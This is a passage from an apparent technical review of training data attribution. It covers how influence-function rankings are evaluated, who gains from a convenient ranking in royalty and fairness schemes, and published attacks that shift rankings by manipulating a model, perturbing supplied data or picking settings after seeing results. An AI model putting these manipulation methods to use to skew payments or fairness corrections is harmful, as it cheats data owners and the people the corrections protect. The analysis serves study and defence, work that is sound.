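Easier tests exist, but they are less informative. One checks whether the scores pick out deliberately mislabelled training examples, but Wang and colleagues say this gives only a partial picture of a method's quality. Another removes the top-ranked examples and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that even scores from untrained networks did better than random selection on the removal test, so a setting can beat that baseline without being good.

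### Average accuracy and the reliability of a single entry

The LDS adds up thousands of scores, so an error in one score barely affects it. The version of WikiText-2 used by Vary and colleagues has 4,656 training passages. Suppose half of them have a true effect of 1 and half have a true effect of −1, and a method gets every one right. If someone then flips one passage's score from 1 to −1, its owner would be rated harmful instead of helpful, but the correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which the LDS measures, would only fall from 1 to about 0.9996.

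Real scores are much further from perfect. EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, reached an LDS of 0.46 on this dataset, and that figure does not show which passages have the wrong scores. Adding up scores also hides how examples work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that subsets can have different effects even when their individual scores, and therefore their predicted sums, are the same.

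Checking one entry by retraining takes a lot of computation, as a rough calculation for CIFAR-10 shows. If the effects of individual images add up, choosing a random half of the 50,000 images produces a variance about 12,500 times the mean squared effect of one image. The variance between seeds is κ = 3.43 times as large, or about 43,000 times the mean squared effect. Changing the seed therefore moves the output roughly 200 times as far as removing a typical image does.

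Some images matter much more than the typical one. For an image with 20 times the typical effect, it would take about 860 runs with the image and 860 without it to bring the standard error down to half the effect. (This assumes that the seed matters as much on the full dataset as on half of it.)

Sindlinger and colleagues took a different approach and checked whether the top-ranked examples were relevant. They did this in four steps:

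1. Choose a property, such as reflexive pronouns, and remove every training sentence that a filter identifies as having it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on the filtered data.
3. Keep the test pairs that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, since the removed sentences probably taught the first model how to handle them.
4. Rank the training sentences for each of these pairs and count how many of the top ten have the property.

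For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing sentences with reflexives lowered accuracy on reflexives from 75% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Removing sentences of the "there are few cars" type lowered accuracy only from 98% to 91%, perhaps because the filter missed some. The table gives the average share of top-ten sentences that had the property.

| Property | Test pairs kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
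|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context ("anymore") | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

Recovering facts, such as which country's capital is Warsaw, was also difficult. No method had more than 35% of relevant sentences in its top ten for the main corpus, or 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

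The scores looked better on average. For most combinations of property, method and amount of training data, sentences with the property had a higher average score than the rest. But seven of the ten sentences at the top of a typical K-FAC ranking for reflexives contained no reflexive, so someone who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that the scores work. TrackStar did much worse than GradSim on questions but better on the other three properties, so a method's performance on one property is a poor guide to its performance on another.

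BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, filled every top ten with sentences containing reflexives. It also matched the best influence method on questions, though it did worse on everything else. A perfect result on this test therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is right, because a method can find relevant sentences without finding the ones that influenced the model.

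The low figures don't prove that the influence rankings are wrong either. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. A model might learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. The ranking should reveal whether a sentence that mentions only Paris helped teach the model that Paris is the capital of France, but the filter can't determine this.

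The test's results also depend on how the team decided which pairs a model had learnt. They compared the total probability of each sentence. When they adjusted for sentence length, K-FAC's share rose from 30% to 46% for reflexives and fell from 51% to 28% for words such as "anymore", where only eight test pairs remained, but the order of the three methods stayed the same. The filters also make mistakes. In a hand check of 100 sentences, the filter for questions found 62% of the sentences it should have found, and 62% of those it flagged were correct.

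For models of this size, the test takes a modest amount of computing time, about 730 GPU-hours to repeat all the reported experiments. But it works only for properties that somebody can filter out, and it removes all the sentences with a property together. It can show that the model learned about reflexives from sentences containing them, but not which of those sentences contributed most. Versions of K-FAC that rank the sentences very differently also get nearly the same result on the test, so an analyst could cite it in support of either ranking.

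## Who gains from a convenient ranking, and what deliberate attacks achieve

People with money at stake have more reason to interfere with a ranking when nobody can easily show that it is wrong. Some want a training example to score higher, some want it lower, and some gain from disturbing the whole ranking.

### What different parties want from a ranking

In data valuation, a buyer pays for each training example according to how much it contributes to the model. Influence scores are one way to measure that contribution, so a seller whose data is valued this way wants its examples to score high. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) point out in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that good data is hard to collect and that some of it, such as DNA data, may be impossible to change. A seller may therefore find it easier to raise the scores of its existing data than to collect better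 data.

An AI company accused of exploiting someone's work wants that work to score low. Malone and Pasquale's *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’* (2026) reports 87 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States as of March 2026. Some companies argue that detailed attribution is unrealistic, according to *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), an article from the law firm Venable. Their argument may have some merit. Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026) describes a study by two MIT researchers of how hard it may be to connect an AI-generated image to any specific source. If a claimant's ranking puts the disputed work first, the company may create enough doubt to deny its influence with one defensible ranking that leaves it out of the top hundred, even if that ranking doesn't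 put it last.

Payment terms affect who cares about the ranking. In *Two components*, the German collecting society GEMA asks for 30% of the net income a provider earns from generative AI music. A provider on these terms pays the same total whichever songs score highest. If rights holders then split the money by influence score, each gains when another's score falls.

Fairness corrections create a different incentive. Some developers use influence scores to weight training examples so that the next model treats two groups of people more equally. Someone who benefits from the unequal treatment can spoil the correction by shifting many scores at once, regardless of which ones rise or fall.

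### Whether influence scores decide payments today

The clearest current examples come from music. The Swedish collecting society STIM licenses its members' songs to AI companies for training and passes two kinds of fee on to the members. STIM divides the training fee equally among all the licensed works, so no ranking affects it. It divides the fee for generated music by attribution, based on which works influenced each output. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM instead uses a rule based on how the AI service used the works in its training data. A songwriter who would earn more under that rule therefore has a reason to argue that the attribution scores are too noisy to use.

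CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* names Sureel as the preferred attribution provider and Songfox, a Stockholm start-up, as the first licensee. Sureel's method is proprietary. According to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*, developers have to build it into the model during training, when it learns "static attribution vectors" that help determine each training example's percentage influence on an output. As described, it differs from an influence function, which an analyst can compute after training.

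Warner Music Group bought Sureel in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG’s Sureel teams up with Symphonic*. A month later the distributor Symphonic announced that its artists could use Sureel to track how AI uses their work and share in the revenue, with payments tied to the "measurable contribution" of each recording, composition or lyric. The companies named no AI developers and gave no revenue terms. Warner, a large owner of music, now controls a company that scores how much each work contributes. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Warner has interfered with a score, but other rights holders have reason to ask how Sureel chooses its settings.

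Canada's SOCAN is at an earlier stage. It approved Musical AI as a technology partner in July 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Canada’s SOCAN names Musical AI as its attribution partner*, and the two are still exploring how to apply the technology in Canada. Musical AI estimates how much of a generated track traces back to particular recordings and compositions. It likens its reports to the split sheets that co-writers use to divide ownership of a song. Sony has reportedly built a system that also estimates each source's contribution, but Thubron's *Sony's new system can identify original tracks inside AI-generated music* describes adoption as the remaining challenge.

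Other companies split revenue by each contributor's share of the dataset, which leaves no influence ranking to dispute. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide among them. Malone and Pasquale also propose a scheme without a ranking, in which AI companies license whatever they train on and auditors check the training data without trying to trace outputs back to it.

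Attribution scores have therefore entered at least one music licence, but none of these sources names influence functions as the method or gives an example of a payment that a score decided. *Computational Copyright* (2023), a research proposal for music royalties, comes closer to the theory. It suggests paying for the training content that causally influenced a generated piece, which in principle means retraining the model on subsets of the data. The incentive to manipulate influence functions in particular is still mostly a prediction about how people will use them. All these arrangements also concern licensing, and they offer little evidence of how a court would treat a score in a liability dispute.

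### Routes to a false ranking

Picking a convenient setting matters more because it takes less effort than other ways of cheating. Researchers have studied several of those other ways, which differ in who can use them and how they might be detected.

| Route | Who can take it | What it takes | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing the scores | Whoever reports them | Almost no work | Scores for different test examples that don't fit together |
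| Manipulating the model | Whoever trains it | Control of training and a purpose-built optimisation | Lower accuracy, or parameters that don't minimise the training loss |
| Altering the training data | A data provider | Similar data and stand-in models, or access to a model's predictions | Filters for unusual examples |

### Inventing the scores

The easiest way to manipulate a ranking would be to make up the scores instead of calculating them. Yadav and colleagues explain why this is risky if an auditor knows the model's parameters and can choose which test examples to request scores for.

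For a fixed model, an influence score is the dot product of the test gradient and a vector that depends only on the training example. In a model with two parameters, suppose a training example scores 3 for a test example with gradient (1, 0) and 2 for one with gradient (0, 1). Its score for a test example with gradient (1, 1) must then be 3 + 2 = 5. If the analyst reports 7, at least one of the three scores is wrong. In a model with $d$ parameters, a training example's scores for $d$ test examples with linearly independent gradients determine its scores for every other test example. The auditor can therefore request those $d$ scores, then request more and check that they fit, all without the training data.

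How practical this is depends on $d$. Yadav and colleagues say the number of queries is on the order of $d$, but they define $d$ as the number of input features in their main text and as the number of parameters in the appendix. The two numbers are equal for a model that separates two classes with one weight per feature, but with more classes there are more parameters than features. The models in the image experiments have 2,048 features and as many as 206,000 parameters. A full check of this kind is infeasible for a language model with billions of parameters, although a partial one might still catch careless fabrication.

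The auditor also can't distinguish a reasonable calculation from one chosen to give a convenient ranking. Scores computed with λ = 0.001 and λ = 1 are both proportional to the test gradient, so an analyst can pass the audit with either. A solver that draws random batches gives slightly inconsistent answers, so the auditor has to allow some discrepancy and might miss small lies.

### Manipulating the model

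Yadav and colleagues therefore study an attacker who calculates every score honestly but on a manipulated model. In their setup, a data provider supplies the training data, and an influence calculator trains a model on it, scores the training examples and publishes both the model and the ranking. The attacker is the influence calculator, who may be working with one of the data sellers. The attacker leaves the training data and test set unchanged and looks for model parameters that produce the wanted ranking while keeping test accuracy close to that of the unmanipulated model.

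They tried this on CIFAR-10 and two smaller image datasets, Oxford-IIIT Pet and Caltech-101. A pretrained ResNet-50 turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and the team trained a logistic regression on those numbers. For each dataset, they picked 50 training images at random and tried to move each one, separately, to first place in the influence ranking.

| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy of the honest model | Moved to first place, at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Moved to first place, any loss of accuracy |
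|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% |
| Caltech-101 | 6,941 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 92.2% | 88% | 94% |

The attack worked better on the smaller collections, where the chosen image had fewer others to outrank. It also worked better on images that started near the top or bottom of the ranking before the attack, because their scores respond more strongly to changes in the parameters. An image near the bottom can therefore be easier to move to first place than one in the middle.

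When the team simply gave the chosen image much more weight in training, the image never ranked first. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, every chosen image could reach the top 300, but only with an 87-point drop in accuracy. The attack's success therefore depends on targeting the influence scores directly. This takes a special algorithm, because a program has to calculate how every score would respond to a change in the parameters. For a model with 206,000 parameters, this step needed more than the 12 GB of memory on a graphics card until the team made it more efficient, which reduced the requirement to 7 GB.

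These success rates are somewhat optimistic for the attacker, because the team tried each attack several times, with different starting points and different limits on how far the parameters could move, and reported the highest rates. A 3-point loss in test accuracy is also easy to see for anyone who has an honest model to compare with, although Yadav and colleagues call the manipulated and honest models indistinguishable by that measure. They measured accuracy on half of CIFAR-10's test images, where 3 points is about seven standard errors. The loss would go unnoticed only if nobody else had trained the model, which is more likely with a large network than with a logistic regression.

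The attack was also weaker when the team computed the scores on test images that the attack had not used. The chosen image tended to slip down the ranking, though it was more likely to stay in the top 300 than in first place. A seller who gets paid for any place in a broad top group is therefore better off than one who needs to come first.

The attack can't promote every example. Yadav and colleagues prove that for any $k$ there is a logistic regression problem with a training example that no choice of parameters can move into the top $k$. Suppose helpful examples get positive scores, there is one test example, and the training set contains $k$ exact copies of it and one example with the same label but the opposite features. The other training examples involve only other features. Whatever the parameters, giving more weight to a copy lowers the test loss, so its score is positive, while giving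 more weight to the opposite example raises the loss, so its score is negative. The opposite example therefore always ranks below the $k$ copies. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are in real data.

The proof in the paper reverses the roles of the two kinds of example because it uses Koh and Liang's convention, in which harmful examples score positive. Yet the paper sorts from the highest score down and calls the top examples the most valuable. Taken literally, this means the experiments rank first the image that most raises the test loss. The attack manipulates the ranking on either reading, but its success rates might differ if the sign were flipped.

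The same team published a revised version at the AISTATS conference under a new title, *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (2026). Its abstract puts more emphasis on how small the changes to the model can be. All the figures above come from the 2024 text, in which the team listed large models as future work. The revised version covers the same kinds of model as the 2024 text, so whether the attacks work on deep networks remains an open question.

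### Distorting a fairness correction

Yadav and colleagues also attacked a fairness correction that Li and Liu proposed in 2022. The correction has three stages:

1. Train a base model and compute influence scores with it.
2. Use the scores to give each training example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to improve fairness without hurting accuracy.
3. Train a new model on the reweighted data and put that one to use.

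The attacker controls only the base model. The attack changed the model's confidence but none of its predicted classes, so its accuracy stayed the same. The gradients and the Hessian both depend on confidence, so the influence scores changed, and the second stage then used the distorted scores.

They measured fairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction. If a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in the other, the gap is 20 points. On three standard datasets, covering income, credit risk and repeat offending, the new model was considerably less fair than it would have been without the attack. The largest difference in the gap was 16%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

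The damage did not grow steadily with the size of the change to the base model, because reweighting and retraining come between the two. This hardly hinders an attacker, who can try several sizes and keep one that works. The attack took far less skill than moving a chosen image to first place, because no particular example had to rank first. Checking the base model's accuracy does not reveal this attack at all, but it usually reveals some trace of the attack on image rankings.

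### When the data provider is the attacker

Sellers who can't influence how the buyer trains the model still control their own data. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who regularly updates a model with data from many providers. For each test example, the developer pays a fixed amount for each of the 100 highest-scoring training examples. The paper limits payment to the top examples because small scores are often unreliable. One provider makes small changes to real examples before handing them over, hoping to collect more of these payments.

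This attacker sees much less than the one in Yadav and colleagues' study. It cannot see the other providers' data, the model's parameters or any of the scores. The paper tests two versions of the attack. In the Shadow Attack, the provider knows what kind of data and training method the developer uses, and it trains stand-in models to estimate which changes to its data will raise its scores. In the Outlier Attack, the provider can only submit inputs to the previous version of the model and see its predictions. This attack works because outliers tend to get large influence scores.

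The table shows the attacker's share of all payments before and after the changes. Data Shapley is an attribution method that averages an example's contribution over many subsets of the training data.

| Model and data | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Influence functions | 0.98% → 4.77% | 0.98% → 6.31% |
| Multilayer perceptron, small digit images | Data Shapley | 1.52% → 4.35% | 1.12% → 2.18% |
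| Convolutional network, MNIST | TRAK | 1.12% → 4.67% | 1.12% → 6.68% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 0.95% → 2.13% | 0.95% → 1.76% |
| Small language model, Shakespeare | TRAK | – | 0.35% → 0.92% |

In the logistic regression test, the attacker supplied about 1% of the training images and received about 1% of the money before the Outlier Attack, then 6.4 times as much after it. The paper's abstract calls this compensation inflation of 643%, but that figure is the new share as a percentage of the old one. The attacker's payment from a $100,000 royalty pool would rise from $980 to $6,310, and the other providers would lose the difference. The attacker gained places in the top 100 for 98% of the test images. Random changes of the same size left its share at 0.97%, so the gain came from choosing the changes deliberately.

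Only the logistic regression test used influence functions. The deep-network tests used TRAK and Data Shapley, so they show that those methods are open to this kind of attack, but not how vulnerable influence functions would be in a deep network. The smallest gains were on ResNet-18, but that test also used harder images and a different attribution method than the logistic regression test, so the reason is unclear.

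*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* also includes a theorem that explains why a provider can plan ahead. Under certain boundedness conditions, changing one of $n$ training examples and retraining changes the other examples' influence scores by an amount of order $1/n$. The altered example also scores about the same on the new model as it would have on the old one. A change that looks profitable on last year's model will therefore probably be profitable on this year's. This attacker benefits from stable scores. Planning should be harder if a new seed reshuffled most of the ranking, as it did in K and Søgaard's small networks. Even then, an outlier with a large score of unpredictable sign would still reach the top 100 for some test examples.

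*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies a related attack on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. One participant raises its measured contribution by adding a little synthetic data to its own training, without much reducing the shared model's accuracy. In the example the paper illustrates, most of the honest participants then receive a smaller share of the credit. The scores measure how much each participant's updates improve the shared model, so they are not influence functions. The paper's examples of how such scores might be used, such as to set payments within a group of hospitals, are hypothetical.

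### Manipulation without noise

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the assumptions behind influence functions, so training to convergence gives the same scores whatever the seed. The fairness experiments used base models of this kind, and the attack still distorted their scores. Manipulation therefore does not require noise, and even a perfectly stable method could be unsafe to base payments on.

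For the same reason, the success rates of these attacks don't measure how noisy influence scores are. Yadav and colleagues call their work "orthogonal" to research on the fragility of influence functions, which examines how far a score is from the true effect of an example. They study how far somebody can move the score by changing the model's parameters. They say the attacks succeed because there are many models that behave alike but have different influential examples.

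In a logistic regression, though, most of those models are not the result of honest training. Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether the published parameters are at least a local minimum of the training loss, which the influence formula assumes anyway. With a penalty on large weights, only one set of parameters passes, so the check would expose any substantial manipulation to an auditor who has the training data and knows the penalty. The auditor could also just train the model again, which takes little computing power. (The team's other suggestion is a cryptographic proof of honest training.)

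This check is much weaker for deep networks. An honestly trained model may fail it because training stopped early, and a model that passes may still have been picked from several seeds for its ranking. Because the estimates are noisy, an analyst can get a different ranking from an ordinarily trained model, with no special algorithm and no loss of accuracy to explain. Selective reporting could therefore be the easier method.

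## Picking settings after seeing the rankings

Selective reporting requires no invented scores, altered data or specially trained model. The argument that it is a cheap way to cheat has three premises:

1. Influence rankings differ across defensible settings.
2. Outsiders have no cheap way to tell which ranking is right.
3. The analyst sees many rankings and shows only the one that suits a client.

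If all three are true, somebody who wants a convenient ranking can get it by searching and doesn't need to mount an attack.

A new seed changes the rankings in small networks, and a different model changes them in fine-tuned language models, but none of the studies discussed here reports how well two rankings agree when only λ differs.

The evidence that outsiders can't check a ranking is stronger. K and Søgaard found that even the results of leave-one-out retraining depend on the random seed. When they changed only the initial weights of their digit network, two leave-one-out rankings had a rank correlation of 0.04 and shared 19% of the examples in their top 10%. So a critic who retrains the model without a disputed example may get a result that another critic using a different seed can't reproduce.

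The third premise is about how people behave, and none of these studies documents anyone picking settings after seeing the rankings. But anyone who tries several values of λ before publishing could do so.

The argument also assumes that some defensible setting produces the ranking the client wants. Rankings could differ a great deal across settings without ever moving the client's example far enough. The effort a search takes therefore depends on how far the example has to move compared with how much its score varies.

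### The price of each choice

A manipulator pays in computation, in any accuracy the model loses, and in the risk of exposure. The computation varies enormously between choices.

Damping is the setting that takes the least compute to change if the analyst has already decomposed the curvature matrix into eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The products $a_jb_j$ in the damped score don't depend on λ, so a new value only changes the weights $1/(h_j+\lambda)$. With 50,000 training examples and gradients projected to 4,096 dimensions, a new ranking takes about 200 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. If the network's gradients are too large to store, the analyst has to compute every training gradient again, but can test ten values of λ in the same pass by comparing each gradient with ten test vectors, one for each value. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA don't produce a decomposition,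 so each λ needs a new solve.

| Choice | Work for one more ranking | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| λ, with decomposed curvature | New weights and a sum for each training example | None |
| λ, with an iterative solver | A new solve for each test example, then dot products | None |
| Another subset of test examples already scored | Addition | None |
| A saved checkpoint | New gradients and curvature | An earlier version of the same model |
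| Seed | A training run, then new gradients and curvature | A different model, usually about as accurate |
| Architecture | A training run, often some tuning, then new gradients and curvature | A different model, perhaps with different accuracy |

Combining five seeds, four checkpoints and ten values of λ gives 200 rankings from five training runs and 20 rounds of computing gradients and curvature. Those five runs take about 2% of the training computation that Park and colleagues used for one LDS evaluation. For a large language model, almost nobody can afford even five pretraining runs, so the search would be limited to λ, the curvature approximation, the test examples and whatever checkpoints the developer saved.

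Some analysts already have extra models to choose from. Park and colleagues average TRAK scores over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data. Suppose an analyst has 20 such models and reports an average over ten. Choosing the ten that score the client's example highest raises its average by about 0.77 standard deviations of the single-model score. The standard error of a ten-model average is 0.32 standard deviations when the models are chosen without looking at their scores, so the analyst can move the result by more than two standard errors without training anything new. Averaging over ten models sounds careful, and a reader would not see how the ten were chosen.

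Changing the settings usually reduces accuracy little or not at all. Changing λ doesn't change the model, and changing the seed rarely makes it noticeably worse. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on a breast-cancer dataset that differed only in their initial weights. All 100 had accuracy within five points of the best, averaging 95%, and their predicted probabilities were nearly identical. On most of the datasets in the study, however, the networks differed greatly in which input features mattered to their predictions. Accuracy would therefore not reveal that somebody had picked one of these networks for its explanation.

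The analyst is also unlikely to be caught, because anyone who repeats the calculation with the published setting will get the published ranking. The evidence of manipulation is in the rankings that the analyst didn't publish. Yadav and colleagues designed an attack that lost up to three points of accuracy in its more discreet version, but they assume that the influence calculation is done honestly and leave attacks on it to future work. Picking λ after seeing the rankings interferes with that calculation, even though every score is correct for the λ reported.

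### How many tries a search takes

A simple model gives the probability that a search succeeds. Let $D$ be the score of the client's example minus the score it has to beat, such as the 100th highest. Suppose that across defensible settings $D$ is normally distributed with mean $-d\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the example falls short by $d$ standard deviations on average. Each independent try then succeeds with probability $p=1-\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The search takes $1/p$ tries on average, and at least one of $k$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

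| Gap $d$ | Chance per try | Average number of tries | Chance of success in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 6 | 97% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 740 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 32,000 | 0.06% |

An example one standard deviation short of the cut-off is almost certain to cross it within 20 tries, while one that is four standard deviations short almost never will. The last row depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, and a distribution with more extreme values would make large gaps much easier to cross.

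K and Søgaard's results allow a rough estimate of how often new seeds could move an example into the top tenth of a ranking. Two influence-function rankings from different initial weights shared 26% of their top tenths. With 1,000 training examples, that means about 74 of the 100 examples in the second top tenth came from the 900 outside the first. An average example outside the top tenth therefore had about an 8% chance of entering it with a new seed. If all 900 had the same chance, 20 new seeds would bring 82% of them into the top tenth at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because some examples have almost no chance with any seed, and unequal chances reduce the total. For TracIn, whose top tenths overlapped by 56%, the same calculation gives at most 63%. These figures are for one test example at a time, and the top tenth is easier to reach than first place.

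Tries are rarely independent. Ten values of λ applied to one trained model all share that model's seed, and neighbouring values give almost the same weights. Suppose that three quarters of the variance of $D$ comes from things that every try shares, such as the trained model, and only a quarter changes between tries. The standard deviation between tries is then only $\sigma/2$. If the shared part is at its average, crossing a gap of 1 takes 44 tries on average instead of 6, as many as a gap of 2 would take with independent tries. When the shared part also varies, 20 tries succeed 47% of the time at $d=1$, down from 97%, and 12% of the time at $d=2$, down from 37%. At $d=1$, these 20 tries succeed less often than four independent ones would.

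The 200 rankings from five seeds, four checkpoints and ten values of λ therefore amount to far fewer than 200 independent tries. A searcher still does better by varying all three than by trying 200 values of λ on one model, which keeps the seed and checkpoint fixed.

### Evidence from psychology and feature explanations

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how this kind of search affects significance tests. They simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so a single test at the usual 5% level should wrongly report an effect 5% of the time. They then ran several reasonable analyses of the same data and counted how often at least one was significant.

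| What the researcher may choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Either of two outcome measures correlated at 0.5, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten participants to each group of 20 after a failed test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to report | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

These figures also show that correlated tries produce fewer false positives than the same number of independent ones. Three independent tests would give a false positive 14.3% of the time, but testing two correlated measures and their average does so only 9.5% of the time, about as often as two independent tests. Combining the options in the table in every possible way gives at least 72 analyses, and with these the simulated researcher found a false effect 60.7% of the time, about as often as with 18 independent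 tests.

Simmons and colleagues also did this with real people. They reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who listened to another song. To get this result, they left out a third song, checked the data after every ten or so participants, and adjusted for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, the difference was not significant.

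Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, tested a search much closer to the one an influence analyst would run. They looked for models whose SHAP values, which estimate how much each input feature contributes to a prediction, supported a conclusion chosen beforehand. They took a random forest with default settings and looked for models in which its most important feature fell outside the top three. They counted a model as defensible if it was at least as accurate as the random forest.

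They tried this in two ways on 23 datasets. In cherry-picking, automated software built models for an hour without considering their explanations, and the team looked through the results afterwards. No model more accurate than the random forest demoted the feature on about a third of the datasets, while almost every more accurate model did on a similar share. In the directed search, the software looked for models with both high accuracy and a low SHAP value for the chosen feature. It found a suitable model within an hour on 15 datasets, including 14 where it took at most six minutes, and the fastest search took three seconds.

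Sharma and colleagues ran 12-hour searches on 92 features and found no defensible model for 20 of them. They attribute the difference to how redundant the features are. If two features carry much of the same information, a model can rely on either one, so the credit in its explanation can shift between them without any loss of accuracy. This isn't possible for a feature that is independent of all the others.

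Training data can be redundant too. Methods disagree about whether two copies of a document deserve a lot of credit or almost none, so the owner of a widely copied document might gain more from searching through settings than the owner of a unique one. This is only an analogy, because none of these studies compared the two cases.

The success rates don't transfer directly to influence rankings either. Sharma and colleagues could change the whole modelling process, and their default random forest was a weak baseline. Pushing a feature out of a top three is also easier than lifting one of 50,000 training examples into a top 100. Their results are more relevant to an AI company that wants a disputed work to rank lower than to a seller who wants first place.

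### Evidence from data valuation

The closest published work concerns a family of data values called semivalues, which includes Data Shapley and leave-one-out. A semivalue measures how much example $z_j$ adds to subsets $S$ of the rest of the data:

$$\psi_j=\sum_{S} w_{|S|}\,\big[U(S\cup\{z_j\})-U(S)\big].$$

Here the utility $U(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the subset $S$, and the weight $w_{|S|}$ depends on the size of $S$. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that an analyst can, with little effort, search reasonable definitions of $U$ for one that favours chosen examples.

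One of their examples is a regression with 100 variables and 1,000 records. A subset of fewer than 100 records has no unique fit, so the analyst must either change the method for small subsets or treat them as worthless. This choice doesn't affect the final model, but it can change who gets the credit. Similarly, a popular software package for data valuation ignores subsets with fewer than five examples by default, which a user may not notice. Leave-one-out uses only the full dataset and the dataset minus one example, so the treatment of small subsets doesn't affect it, but the choice of performance measure does.

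Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, tested how much the choice of performance measure affects the ranking of training examples. They ranked the examples once by their contribution to accuracy and once by their contribution to the F1-score, another common measure of classifier quality. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings for some of their datasets, which is the share of pairs of examples in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Data Banzhaf is a semivalue that gives every subset equal weight.

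| Dataset | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, switching from accuracy to F1 reversed the order of nearly three quarters of all pairs under Data Shapley. An analyst who preferred the other order could make that switch, and hardly anyone would object to either metric. Under Data Banzhaf, the switch reversed only about 6% of pairs. Data Banzhaf was more stable on most of the datasets, though not on Pol.

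Tamine and colleagues explain these changes with a geometric picture that also applies to the choice of test examples for influence scores. Suppose an analyst has scored every training example on two groups of test examples. Each training example is a point in a plane, with its two scores as coordinates. Weighting the groups means choosing a direction in the plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. As the direction turns, two examples swap places only when it passes through a direction in which they tie.

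An analyst can therefore calculate every ranking that the weights allow instead of trying weights at random. With many test examples, finding weights that put a chosen example first is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. Ordinary software quickly finds such weights or proves that none exist, so the toy model's random tries make this part of the search look harder than it is. The hard part is justifying the weights, since few readers would accept a test set in which one photograph counts 37 times as much as another.

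### Which examples a search can move

An analyst who chooses a setting after seeing the rankings can use noise to favour a client, even though a new seed is as likely to lower the client's example as to raise it. If the setting is fixed in advance, the noise adds no bias on average. But if the analyst runs 20 independent tries, keeps the best and discards the other 19, the result is biased even though each try on its own is unbiased. The best of the 20 is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

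A better objection is that some examples have effects too strong for noise to hide. Nguyen and colleagues found only a few such examples and recommend trusting attribution scores only for them. If a training image is almost identical to the test image, its lead may be four or five standard deviations, and no reasonable number of tries would remove it. This protects some owners, but disputes about payment are likely to involve examples near the cut-off. If a buyer pays for the top 100, the owners of the 90th and 110th examples have the most to gain or lose from a small change. An example that is stable across seeds may still change rank when the analyst changes λ or the test set.

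Many owners have thousands of examples, and a total over many examples varies less, relative to its size, than a single score. Suppose an owner's examples fall short of what the owner needs by an average of 0.2 standard deviations each. If the noise is independent between examples, the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of examples $m$, but the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt m$. The total shortfall is therefore $0.2\sqrt m$ standard deviations of the total, which is 2 for 100 examples and 4 for 400. A search over settings would then be very unlikely to hurt or help a large publisher.

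Independence is doubtful here, however, because one owner's examples often resemble each other. Examples whose gradients point in similar directions gain or lose together when λ changes the weights of those directions. If the noise in any two of the owner's examples has a correlation of $r$, the gap becomes

$$d_m=\frac{0.2\,\sqrt m}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\,r}}.$$

With $r=0.05$, the gap for 400 examples falls from 4 to about 0.87, and it stays below 0.9 no matter how many examples the owner has. A correlation too small to notice in any one pair can therefore make the total easy to move. None of the studies discussed here reports this correlation for the works of a single author, photographer or label, so it isn't clear how much protection a larger collection gives.

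### When the other side can search too

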